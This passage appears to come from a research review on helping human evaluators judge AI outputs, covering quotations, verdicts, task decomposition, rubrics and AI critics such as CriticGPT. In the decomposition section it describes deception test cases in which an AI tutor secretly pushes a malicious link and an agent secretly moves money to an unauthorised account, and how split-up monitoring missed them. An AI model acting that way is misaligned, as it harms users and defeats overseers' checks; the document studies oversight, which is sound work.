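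The result for quotations is less certain than the harm from reasoning and verdicts. If quotations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 2.3% of experiments. That passes the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but there were nine, and a standard correction for that number would lower the threshold to about 0.6%. The drop in accuracy when people saw reasoning and a wrong verdict would still be clearly significant after the same correction. Among the assisted groups, the quotation group did significantly better than the group with a verdict and confidence score and the group with opposing cases, but not significantly better than the other six.

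A follow-up offered new evaluators a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided evaluators scored 68.9% and those given quotations scored 72.4%, a difference that was no longer significant. Even with the bonus, evaluators who saw the assistant's reasoning along with its verdicts were still misled when the verdicts were wrong.

### When evaluators gain experience

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with three of the forms of assistance and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. On the same 280 sentences, unaided evaluators scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group had reached with quotations. Quotations no longer gave a clear benefit. Evaluators who saw the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, scored 70.0%, below those without help. Showing the output without confidence scores made no clear difference.

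The simplest explanation is that experienced people had become good at finding evidence, so the assistant was saving them a search they could already do. Or they may have learned from the assistant. People could join more than one group, so some of the unaided evaluators may have seen in earlier sessions which searches it ran and which sentences it quoted. In that case, its help had a lasting effect, even though the comparison with unaided evaluators no longer showed one. Some participants had also done fact-checking work for other teams, and the study cannot separate these effects.

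The later wave matters because many professional raters of AI outputs are experienced. Menick and colleagues, for instance, took training data only from raters who had first shown that they agreed closely with the researchers. Experienced evaluators might still benefit when the evidence is hard to find, as a trial protocol may be, but these sentences from a general chatbot don't test that.

### Source passages compared with explanations

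An earlier experiment directly compared source passages with an AI model's account of them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to try to fool readers, and half the claims were false.

The workers were divided into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program, nearly 1,900 words in all. The third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, including its verdict, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

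On average, passages and explanations worked about equally well. Accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% for the claims alone. Explanations were also much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim against 2.5. The difference appeared when Si and colleagues separated the claims that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong:

| What evaluators saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
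|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

With only an explanation, people did worse than random guessing on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. When they were given the passages as well, they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they were probably reading the passages, but their accuracy on those claims was still 11 points lower than with passages alone. Si and colleagues did not report a significance test for this difference, and with 16 people in each group it could be due to chance. Still, its direction matches the DeepMind result that adding reasoning and verdicts to quotations does harm.

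When people caught ChatGPT's mistakes from its explanation alone, it was often because the explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without an outside source. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

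*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on both sources and contradictions. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions after seeing a fictional AI system's answer to each one. Half the system's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

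| What accompanied the AI's answer | Participants' accuracy where it was right | Participants' accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Accuracy on wrong answers is so low partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people had gotten wrong in a pilot test. On these questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

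Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on all four occasions when they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they had not. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to open links. The linked pages were generally accurate and relevant, but most people who opened one when the AI was wrong still gave the wrong answer.

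Links can also reassure people who never check them. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own answers was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without. Several participants wrote that just seeing links made an answer more believable. An evaluator can read a quotation on the screen without clicking anything, which is one reason Menick and colleagues chose quotations over links to whole pages. None of these experiments directly compared quotations with links.

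Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Participants who saw a contradictory explanation were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent one. An assistant could point out such contradictions as well as supply quotations, although most people in this experiment still accepted the wrong answer after seeing a contradictory explanation.

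### Does evidence help by leaving the conclusion open?

A natural explanation for these findings is that an evaluator who sees only a quotation has to work out what it implies, whereas one who sees a verdict can simply adopt it. This fits the harm the DeepMind researchers found when they showed verdicts alongside reasoning or confidence scores, and the weaker results Si and colleagues got when they added an explanation to the passages.

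It explains the lack of harm better than it explains the benefit. Search results without selected quotations and the two opposing cases also left the conclusion open, but the search results made no clear difference and the opposing cases did not help. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, opposing explanations prevented the worst over-reliance, but people lost much of the benefit of a correct single explanation.

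One false claim in that experiment, that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, shows why opposing explanations are hard to use. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia for third place when arguing for the claim and for fifth place when arguing against it. Readers without the passages could not tell which citation was right. The relevant line from Wikipedia would have helped them more than two explanations that left the question open.

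Sources can also help when the assistant has already stated its conclusion. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, every response included the AI's answer, and links still made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Withholding the conclusion may still make the help safer.

Extra effort is also not enough to explain the benefit. Every form of help in the DeepMind study made people slower, and the group with search results alone took the longest but gained almost nothing. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy.

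Most plausibly, the benefit comes from the content of well-chosen quotations, and leaving out the assistant's verdict limits the damage when the assistant is wrong. Even without the verdict, the quotations are not neutral, because the assistant chose them. They raised accuracy by 8.0 points where its verdict was right and by 2.5 points where it was wrong. The choice of quotations may have partly revealed the verdict, or there may have been better evidence for the sentences the assistant got right.

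A cleaner test would show two groups the same quotations and give one of them the assistant's verdict too, without its reasoning. None of the ten DeepMind groups saw only quotations and a verdict, because verdicts appeared either without quotations or with the assistant's reasoning as well.

### When genuine quotations mislead

A program can confirm that a quotation appears on a page, but that alone doesn't make the quotation good evidence. The hardest problem is choosing which evidence to quote. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for references that labellers find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

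A hypothetical example shows how much selection matters. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, 80% of the relevant web pages support it, and if it is false, 10% do. An evaluator who picks one page at random and finds that it supports the claim should raise the claim's probability from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

Now suppose the assistant reads 20 such pages, each independent of the others, and shows the evaluator one that supports the claim. If the claim is true, the assistant will almost certainly find one. If it is false, the chance of finding at least one is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The quotation should therefore raise the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.88), or about 53%. The quotation could be the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to know how the assistant found it to judge how strongly it supports the claim.

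The assistant in the DeepMind study searched for contradicting material as well as support, and its interface showed evaluators every search query and the results. A careful evaluator could therefore notice a one-sided search, but might not notice that a document was missing. If the organisers of the drug trial had raised the dose to 50 mg in a later amendment and the search missed it, a genuine quotation from the original protocol would lead the evaluator to reject a correct report.

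The source itself may be wrong. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported by their quotations. When raters instead compared the same answers, without the quotations, to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. Some of the quotations came from fiction or satire, or used a metaphor that the model had taken literally.

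WebGPT also sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and when asked whether a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. An evaluator therefore has to judge whether the source is reliable as well as whether it supports the claim. Nakano and colleagues gave labellers instructions on which sources to trust, but acknowledged that the instructions involved difficult choices that people would disagree about.

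A quotation from a reliable source can also have little bearing on the claim. GopherCite was asked for the date on which "the pubs ran dry" in the poem *9-3*. It answered with a date in March 1977 and quoted a verse about the pubs running dry that contained no date. Raters marked the answer as unsupported. It would be harder to notice that a quoted sentence giving a dose of 5 mg came from an earlier trial of the same drug.

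Evidence can also be missing. For 18.5% of the claims in the test set used by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages lacked at least one sentence needed to check them, and people who relied on the passages were much less accurate on those claims. One participant judged it true that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, which was false, after finding a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven. When the passages don't mention a claim, the claim may be false or the search may have been poor, and an evaluator who sees only the passages can't easily tell which.

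For many judgments about AI outputs, such as whether an argument is sound or a new program works, there is no document to quote. By contrast, every sentence in Jain and colleagues' test contained something to verify, because they left out any that one of their trained fact-checkers had marked as not needing assessment. Even in the drug-trial comparison, where the protocol can settle which dose is right, the evaluator still has to decide how much a wrong dose should count against a well-written report.

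## Splitting one judgment into smaller ones

Decomposition splits the question of which report is better into subtasks small enough to answer well, and adds a way to turn the answers into a choice. The assistant may write only the subtasks, or it may also answer some of them and combine the results.

### Claims, criteria and reasoning steps

To split by claim, the assistant lists the factual statements in an output, and the evaluator decides whether each one is true or whether a source supports it. The fact-checking assistant of Jain and colleagues rejects a sentence if any claim in it is inaccurate. That rule wouldn't help an evaluator choose between two forty-page reports if both contain a false claim, as they probably do. The evaluator would have to count or weigh the false claims instead.

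An evaluator can split a judgment by criterion using a rubric, a list of things a good output should do or contain. They score the output on each item and add up the points. Yang and colleagues gave their lawyers rubrics that added points for structure, style and substance, and subtracted points for invented or irrelevant material.

Splitting a judgment by reasoning step makes later questions depend on earlier answers. To check whether the drug lowered blood pressure more than a placebo, an evaluator might work out the fall in the treatment group, then the fall in the placebo group, then the difference.

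| Split by | What the evaluator answers | How the answers combine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Is this statement true, or does the source support it? | One false claim fails the output, or the evaluator counts the false claims | A simple count treats a wrong dose like a misspelt name |
| Criterion | How far does the output meet this requirement? | The evaluator adds up the points, often with weights | Weights chosen in advance may not suit the case |
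| Reasoning step | What follows at this step, given the earlier answers? | The last answer settles the question | An early mistake carries through to the end |

An evaluator can get every subtask right and still reach the wrong result. Suppose a ten-point rubric gives three points for clear writing, two for organisation, three for coverage and two for correct dosing. Report A loses only the two dosing points, for a tenfold error, and scores 8. Report B gets full marks for coverage and dosing, one point for clarity and none for organisation, so it scores 6. Every score is correct, but the report with the dosing error ranks higher. A rule disqualifying any report with a wrong dose would prevent this, but only if the rubric's author thought to include it.

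### How small errors add up

Splitting a judgment can also make it less accurate when the final answer depends on every part. Suppose an evaluator must get ten subtasks right and answers each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the same person could make the whole judgment at once with 70% accuracy, splitting it would be a mistake. For all ten answers to be right 95% of the time, accuracy on each subtask would have to be about 99.5%.

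The 60% figure depends on the errors being independent. If the evaluator's mistakes always fell on the same few reports, all ten answers would be right 95% of the time. If no two mistakes ever fell on the same report, the figure would be 50%.

It also depends on how the answers combine. If they are added up as points, one wrong answer changes the total only slightly, and it changes the choice only when the two totals are close. Under the same assumptions, at least nine of the ten answers are right 91% of the time. A strict rule, which fails a report if any claim is rejected, can often fail reports that contain no errors. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, all true, and the evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. The chance of at least one wrong rejection is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, so the report would fail more often than it passed.

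### From two proposals in 2018 to AI-written subtasks

Two proposals from 2018 made decomposition a central idea in research on supervising AI. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model answers the easier questions in the next round. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first train AI systems to help with smaller evaluation tasks, then use those systems to help judge the outputs of a more capable one. Both methods depend on being able to split hard judgments into parts that a person, or a model the person already trusts, can handle.

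In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a version in which the model did the splitting and most of the answering. They called it subtask delegation, and it had four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence from 0 to 1.
3. A person answers the subtasks on which its confidence is below 0.8, and may correct the others.
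4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into one final answer.

People had to answer roughly two of the nine subtasks, and the model's average confidence in its answers to the other seven was 0.94. Even if that confidence were accurate and the errors independent, all seven answers would be correct only 65% of the time.

The test used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence in its overall answer. After attention checks, 59 online workers remained in the delegation group. The table shows the number of questions on which the majority answer was correct, calculated from the percentages Xu and colleagues report.

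| Questions | People unaided | People with delegated subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search, facts to look up | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, specialist questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| BIG-Bench, mostly reasoning puzzles | 13 of 46 | 12 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
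| Three sets of conversations to check for deception | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| All | 43 of 122 | 36 of 122 | 46 of 122 |

Delegation raised scores by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but lowered them by 41.7 on GPQA Diamond. These changes come from two, four, two and five questions, respectively. The samples are too small to establish how much splitting helps, though they can suggest where it might work.

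The FACTS Search result makes sense because many of its questions require combining several separate facts. Nearly half of the subtasks went to people, who could look up one fact at a time. On Humanity's Last Exam, the two correct answers were to very specialised questions, one about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata. The subtasks gave people something definite to search for.

People's answers probably contributed little to the gain on QuALITY. People answered only 0.5% of the subtasks, while the model answered the rest and wrote the final answer. The final score also matched the model's own. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting the task helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages, but the gain could come just from the model being better than unaided people at reading long texts.

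GPQA questions were harder to divide because many require the solver to satisfy several scientific constraints at once. On some, the model answered every subtask with confidence of at least 0.9, so the rule assigned none to people, and the combined answer was still wrong. Some BIG-Bench logic puzzles had a similar problem, in that the model translated each character's statement into formal logic but did not make solving the puzzle one of the subtasks.

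### When the question disappears

On the deception tasks, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the judgment into ten subtasks about gardening, covering weeds, groundcover plants and how to keep cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered all of them itself. Neither set included a subtask on whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

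Accuracy fell to zero on all three deception datasets, from 57%, 17% and 100%. (The paper's introduction gives the change as zero percentage points, but the detailed results show scores of zero.) Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 0 out of 17 suggests that the final answers either did not address the question or kept giving the same wrong answer. Outside the deception tasks, delegation raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 36 out of 105, so these 17 questions account for the entire loss.

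An evaluator comparing the drug-trial reports could run into the same problem. An assistant might split the task into questions about how the drug works, who took part and what side effects they had, and answer all of them correctly from the reports. If none of the questions involves comparing the reports with the protocol, the evaluator could get through them all without checking the dose.

Xu and colleagues suggest having the model first identify the type of task, so that a deception task produces questions about the AI's behaviour. They also suggest limiting the split to five or six subtasks and always including the one that settles the answer. Alternatively, they propose dropping decomposition for these tasks and showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

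The paper gives two incompatible accounts of what participants saw. In its description of the interface and its screenshot caption, the model's proposed answer appeared beside each subtask. Elsewhere, it states that participants did not see the model's answers, and gives this as the reason delegation did not produce the over-reliance found when people saw the model's two most likely answers. The description of the interface is more detailed, so participants probably did see the answers, which would undermine that explanation. The figures are also too uncertain to rule out over-reliance. Individual accuracy went from 43.5% to 35.8% where the model was right and from 19.3% to 20.5% where it was wrong, and neither change was statistically significant.

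### A larger test that kept the goal in view

Shi and colleagues revised the method and tried it on a much larger scale, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions covered topics including cultural facts, unsafe plans for household robots, deceptive AI messages and choices between two chatbot replies. The 416 evaluators, recruited online, made 35,613 judgments, three per question in each of three conditions. One group worked unaided, one saw a list of candidate answers, and one used what the researchers call iterative subtask delegation.

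In the new version, Gemini 3 Flash first states the overall goal, then splits the question into subtasks and explains why each one matters to that goal. It answers each subtask several times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. When its confidence is high, it fills in the answer for the evaluator to accept or edit. The evaluator answers the rest. The model then either splits the unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response for the evaluator to review.

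The majority answer was correct for 64.5% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it. Shi and colleagues then separated the questions by whether Gemini had answered them correctly on its own. Evaluators' accuracy rose by 11.5 points, to about 89%, on the questions Gemini got right, and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong.

One dataset's questions concern when laws or medical facts justify treating groups of people differently. On its test portion, unaided evaluators got 37.9% right and those with delegated subtasks got 72.4%, the same as Gemini alone. On SHADE-Arena, one of the sources of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, evaluators with delegated subtasks got 71.7% right, again the same as Gemini alone and about 11 points more than unaided evaluators. Stating the goal seems to have prevented the collapse to zero, but evaluators may mainly have been adopting the model's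 answers.

They often had little else to do. On the questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no unanswered subtasks. The assistant had no web search, although the version of Gemini used for comparison had it on these questions and on FACTS Search. In the test portion of FACTS Search, evaluators did slightly worse with delegation (76.7%) than without it (80.4%).

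### Two cases where the split misled people

Shi and colleagues examined some of the questions where assistance changed people's answers most. These cases show how splitting can fail, but not how often.

In one example, evaluators chose between two chatbot replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Reply A addressed the user's specific point and ended with a question. Reply B opened with generic reassurance. Much of the remaining text was the same in both. The user had preferred A, and all three unaided evaluators also chose it.

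With delegation, the model filled in the answers before the evaluators began. One subtask was to pick the reply that validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and the model answered B with 100% confidence. Another was to pick the better reply overall, and the model answered B with 80% confidence. All three evaluators chose B.

The subtask about empathy was based on the assumption that more reassurance makes a better reply, which is part of what the evaluators had to decide. The subtask about the better reply was the original question, so its filled-in answer was a verdict presented as one step among several. Evaluators who saw the subtasks took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for those working alone, so they were not simply rushing. Choosing B was not necessarily bad reasoning, since the reference label is one user's preference and the evaluators did not see the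 earlier conversation, but the case clearly shows that the split changed people's minds.

The other case was a factual puzzle from FACTS Search. The task was to identify a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after an unnamed Danish film producer. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. One of the three unaided evaluators found it, after almost ten minutes.

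None of the three evaluators with delegation found the right director. Each received different subtasks, with a different starting point filled in. One started from Ole Palsbo, born in 1909, and arrived at Thomas Vinterberg, born in 1969. The 60-year gap was right, but Palsbo was the wrong producer. The others started from Sophus Madsen and Ole Olsen and ended with two more wrong directors. In the first evaluator's session, Refn came up in the opening round as a possible answer with 60% confidence, but the next round of subtasks led away from him.

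Gemini's final answer to this question was correct, but evaluators saw only the subtasks. The usual measure of over-reliance would miss this failure because it covers only questions where the model's final answer is wrong. A majority vote would not help either, since the three evaluators each gave a different answer.

### How scoring distorted the comparison

Before settling on these results, Shi and colleagues found two problems unrelated to how well people judged. The first was an unequal number of votes. They had counted data from before they built their rating platform as unaided judgments, so each FACTS Search question had an average of 7.26 unaided answers but only about 3.15 assisted ones. Larger groups tend to give better majority answers. If each person is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three votes and 87% with seven. The extra votes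 made unaided judgments look better than assisted ones on FACTS Search, while the corrected comparison at that stage showed the reverse. The researchers removed the older data.

The second problem favoured the assistant. Each question about cultures needed four true-or-false answers, and the program that read them discarded any reply that wasn't in one exact format, such as "1. TRUE", which has a full stop instead of a colon. This removed 25.8% of the unaided judgments but only 0.08% of those made with delegation, because the assisted interface controlled how people entered their answers. The missing judgments accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on this dataset. With a more flexible program, the researchers recovered 1,376 judgments and had three per question in every group.

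The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers recruited for each condition separately, and their records do not show that people were assigned at random, so they describe the results as comparisons between groups rather than effects of the assistance. The unaided group also had more practice. Its 11 people made about 175 judgments each on the 640 robot plans, while the 43 people with delegation made about 45 each. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy was 89.7% unaided and 84.9% with delegation. Practice could explain some of that gap, since it appeared to matter in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments.

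### Rubrics for people and for AI graders

A rubric avoids some of these problems because people can write it before they see the outputs, and it doesn't have to contain any of the assistant's answers. But it still has to cover the right things. The lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues did worse with expert-written rubrics than with direct comparisons, and the gap was much larger when the researchers pooled the judgments on each task. Rankings based on direct comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), compared with 0.150 for rankings based on rubric scores.

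One reason is that the better and the worse document received the same score in about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion. Where the scores differed, the better document more often got the higher one. A rubric with 20 criteria would then have only about five that separated the two documents, and some of those would favour the worse one. Removing the deductions for errors and irrelevant material made little difference to the lawyers' results.

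The experiment does not isolate the effect of splitting, because lawyers with a rubric scored one document at a time while the others saw two side by side. The researchers also varied qualities such as depth and nuance, which the rubrics may not have been designed to measure. Length also helped the direct comparisons, as the study's earlier results show. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide a direct comparison rather than to produce a separate score.

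*RubricBench* (2026) describes a small test of that combination. Two experienced annotators each judged 100 pairs of outputs, once with human-written rubrics and once with rubrics generated by a Gemini model. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% with the generated ones. When Gemini judged the pairs, its accuracy was 83.0% and 54.0%, respectively. Using human-written rubrics instead of generated ones raised accuracy by about 30 points, while using human evaluators instead of Gemini raised it by less than 10.

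The comparison used only two annotators, so the exact figures could easily change. It also had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether the generated rubrics were harmful or just unhelpful. But the gap is large enough to matter for any assistant that writes its own subtasks, because an evaluator who carefully follows a poor list may do little better than chance.

A clearer rubric can make raters agree more without making their judgments more accurate. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh and Shelby (2026) studied rubrics for scoring essays and for checking whether responses followed instructions. AI raters agreed with people more when the rubric included representative examples and extra context, and tended to agree with them less when it was more complex. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric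 made AI judges agree more with one another about the quality of summaries but brought them no closer to the human ratings.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, directly compared two ways for AI graders to use a rubric, testing both on student essays and on AI responses to harmful requests. In the simple method, a model read the full rubric and gave one score. In the split method, another model turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation program chose the weights for combining the scores.

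The simple method was more accurate in all ten comparisons (five models on two datasets). On the essays, GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' score by an average of 11.9% of the scale with the simple method and 15.5% with the split one. On the harmful requests, the averages were 10.5% and 19.6%. One likely reason is that the optimisation program chose the weights using artificial examples, which may not have resembled the real ones. The criteria might have worked better with different weights.

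Dev and colleagues also tried asking about one item at a time and adding up the yes-or-no answers. On biology questions with up to 22 items each, this reduced the average error of the three smaller models but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that itemising helps most when a grader has trouble keeping track of a long list. On records of AI agents ordering DNA, itemising increased the error of all five models.

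People might benefit more than these models did, since an evaluator with half an hour also struggles to keep forty pages in mind. The RAND experiment can't show whether they would, because the models were already old when the report appeared and the few non-experts who graded essays and biology answers for comparison used only the single rubric.

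## Pointing the evaluator at possible errors

An evaluator with no help has to search both drug-trial reports for mistakes without knowing whether there are any. With half an hour for eighty pages, they have about 22 seconds a page. If an assistant marks six passages as suspect and each takes two minutes to check, the evaluator spends 12 minutes on those passages and has 18 left for the rest. Their main job is then to decide whether each alleged flaw is real and how much it matters.

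Checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it, but not always. If the assistant writes that Report A's dose is ten times too high and attaches the line from the protocol, the evaluator can confirm it in seconds. If the assistant writes that Report A used the wrong statistical test, the evaluator may not know enough to agree or disagree.

The assistant can direct the evaluator's attention in three ways: by writing critiques, highlighting passages, or flagging whole items so that the evaluator reads only those. In each case, a false alarm takes time to check and may mislead the evaluator, but they can see it and reject it, whereas nothing alerts them to a flaw the assistant misses.

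### Critics trained on human criticism

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested written critiques of summaries that each covered a single aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People wrote summaries and critiques, and judged whether critiques were helpful. The researchers then trained language models to imitate people on all three tasks. One summary, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

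In the main experiment, labellers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others first saw eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful it predicted they would be. They could adopt any of these with a click and then edit it. With this help, labellers produced about 50% more critiques in roughly the same time. Most came straight from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but labellers also reported more major and critical ones.

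Labellers who list more critiques with AI help could be accepting bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI help.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 73% of critiques from people working alone and 71% from people with help. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Because the valid share hardly changed, invalid critiques must have increased too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

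Saunders and colleagues found that the models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, with no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. An assistant may therefore detect that something is wrong with Report A but be unable to point the evaluator to the dose.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

It is hard to train a critic on ordinary outputs because the people who rank its critiques may not know what the real flaws are. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by creating flaws on purpose. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model of the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI trained it mostly on programs that ChatGPT had written and people had then damaged:

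1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program and describes it, as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, which keeps the bugs difficult.
3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the damaged program, recording whether each one caught the bug and whether it invented others or complained about trivial points.
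4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score well.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the same programs alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

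A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward + m × number of passages criticised

where m sets how much weight length gets. Suppose a cautious critique has a reward of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while a longer one has a reward of 1.2 and criticises five. With m = 0.1, the cautious critique wins by 2.2 to 1.7. With m = 0.5, the longer one wins by 3.7 to 3.0. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection for each one.

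People can filter out some of the bugs that CriticGPT invents. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than they did alone. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided people. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

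This large gap mixes two effects. The critic selected the answers behind the 24% figure, so they were probably worse than average to begin with. The critiques may also have lowered the ratings, either by helping reviewers see real problems or by leading them to rate the answers too harshly.

### Evaluators who had worked with critiques before

Critiques may also change how people judge after they stop seeing them. In autumn 2023, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues asked people with relevant education to rate short AI answers about climate change (*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, 2024). GPT-4 wrote a critique for each of eight qualities, including accuracy, completeness and tone. When it criticised the content of an answer, it had to quote supporting passages from Wikipedia.

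The researchers compared three groups rating GPT-4's answers. People who had the critiques reported the most problems, and people who had never worked with critiques reported the fewest. People who had used critiques on earlier answers but had none for these fell in between. They may have learned what to look for, as experienced fact-checkers seem to have done in the DeepMind experiments, or they may simply have become more critical. Nobody had established which of the reported problems were real.

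In a smaller test with known answers, the researchers wrote 30 examples with one deliberate problem each, and three people judged every example. The majority identified the problem in 23 of the 30 examples (77%) with critiques and 18 (60%) without. The difference of five examples is in the same direction as the OpenAI results but is too small to give a precise estimate.

Raters who found the critiques less helpful gave the answers higher ratings. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not follow the critiques blindly, but the same pattern would appear if the best answers had few problems for the critic to report. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that false critiques may have convinced some raters, and that the critiques may have helped with only some kinds of problems.

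### Where critics stand in 2026

AI systems have since become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on policy research papers. Early in 2025, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in a set of papers with one error each. That figure doesn't account for false or trivial reports, so an evaluator may still have to separate those from the real errors.

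Experts who read AI critiques describe the same mixture. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They said some AI reviews made valid points that all the human reviewers had missed. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought that some of the human reviewers' points could only come from years of experience. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after the AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews, some participants praised them for catching technical mistakes that people had overlooked, while others complained of factual errors and misreadings. These opinions about the critiques don't show whether the final decisions improved.

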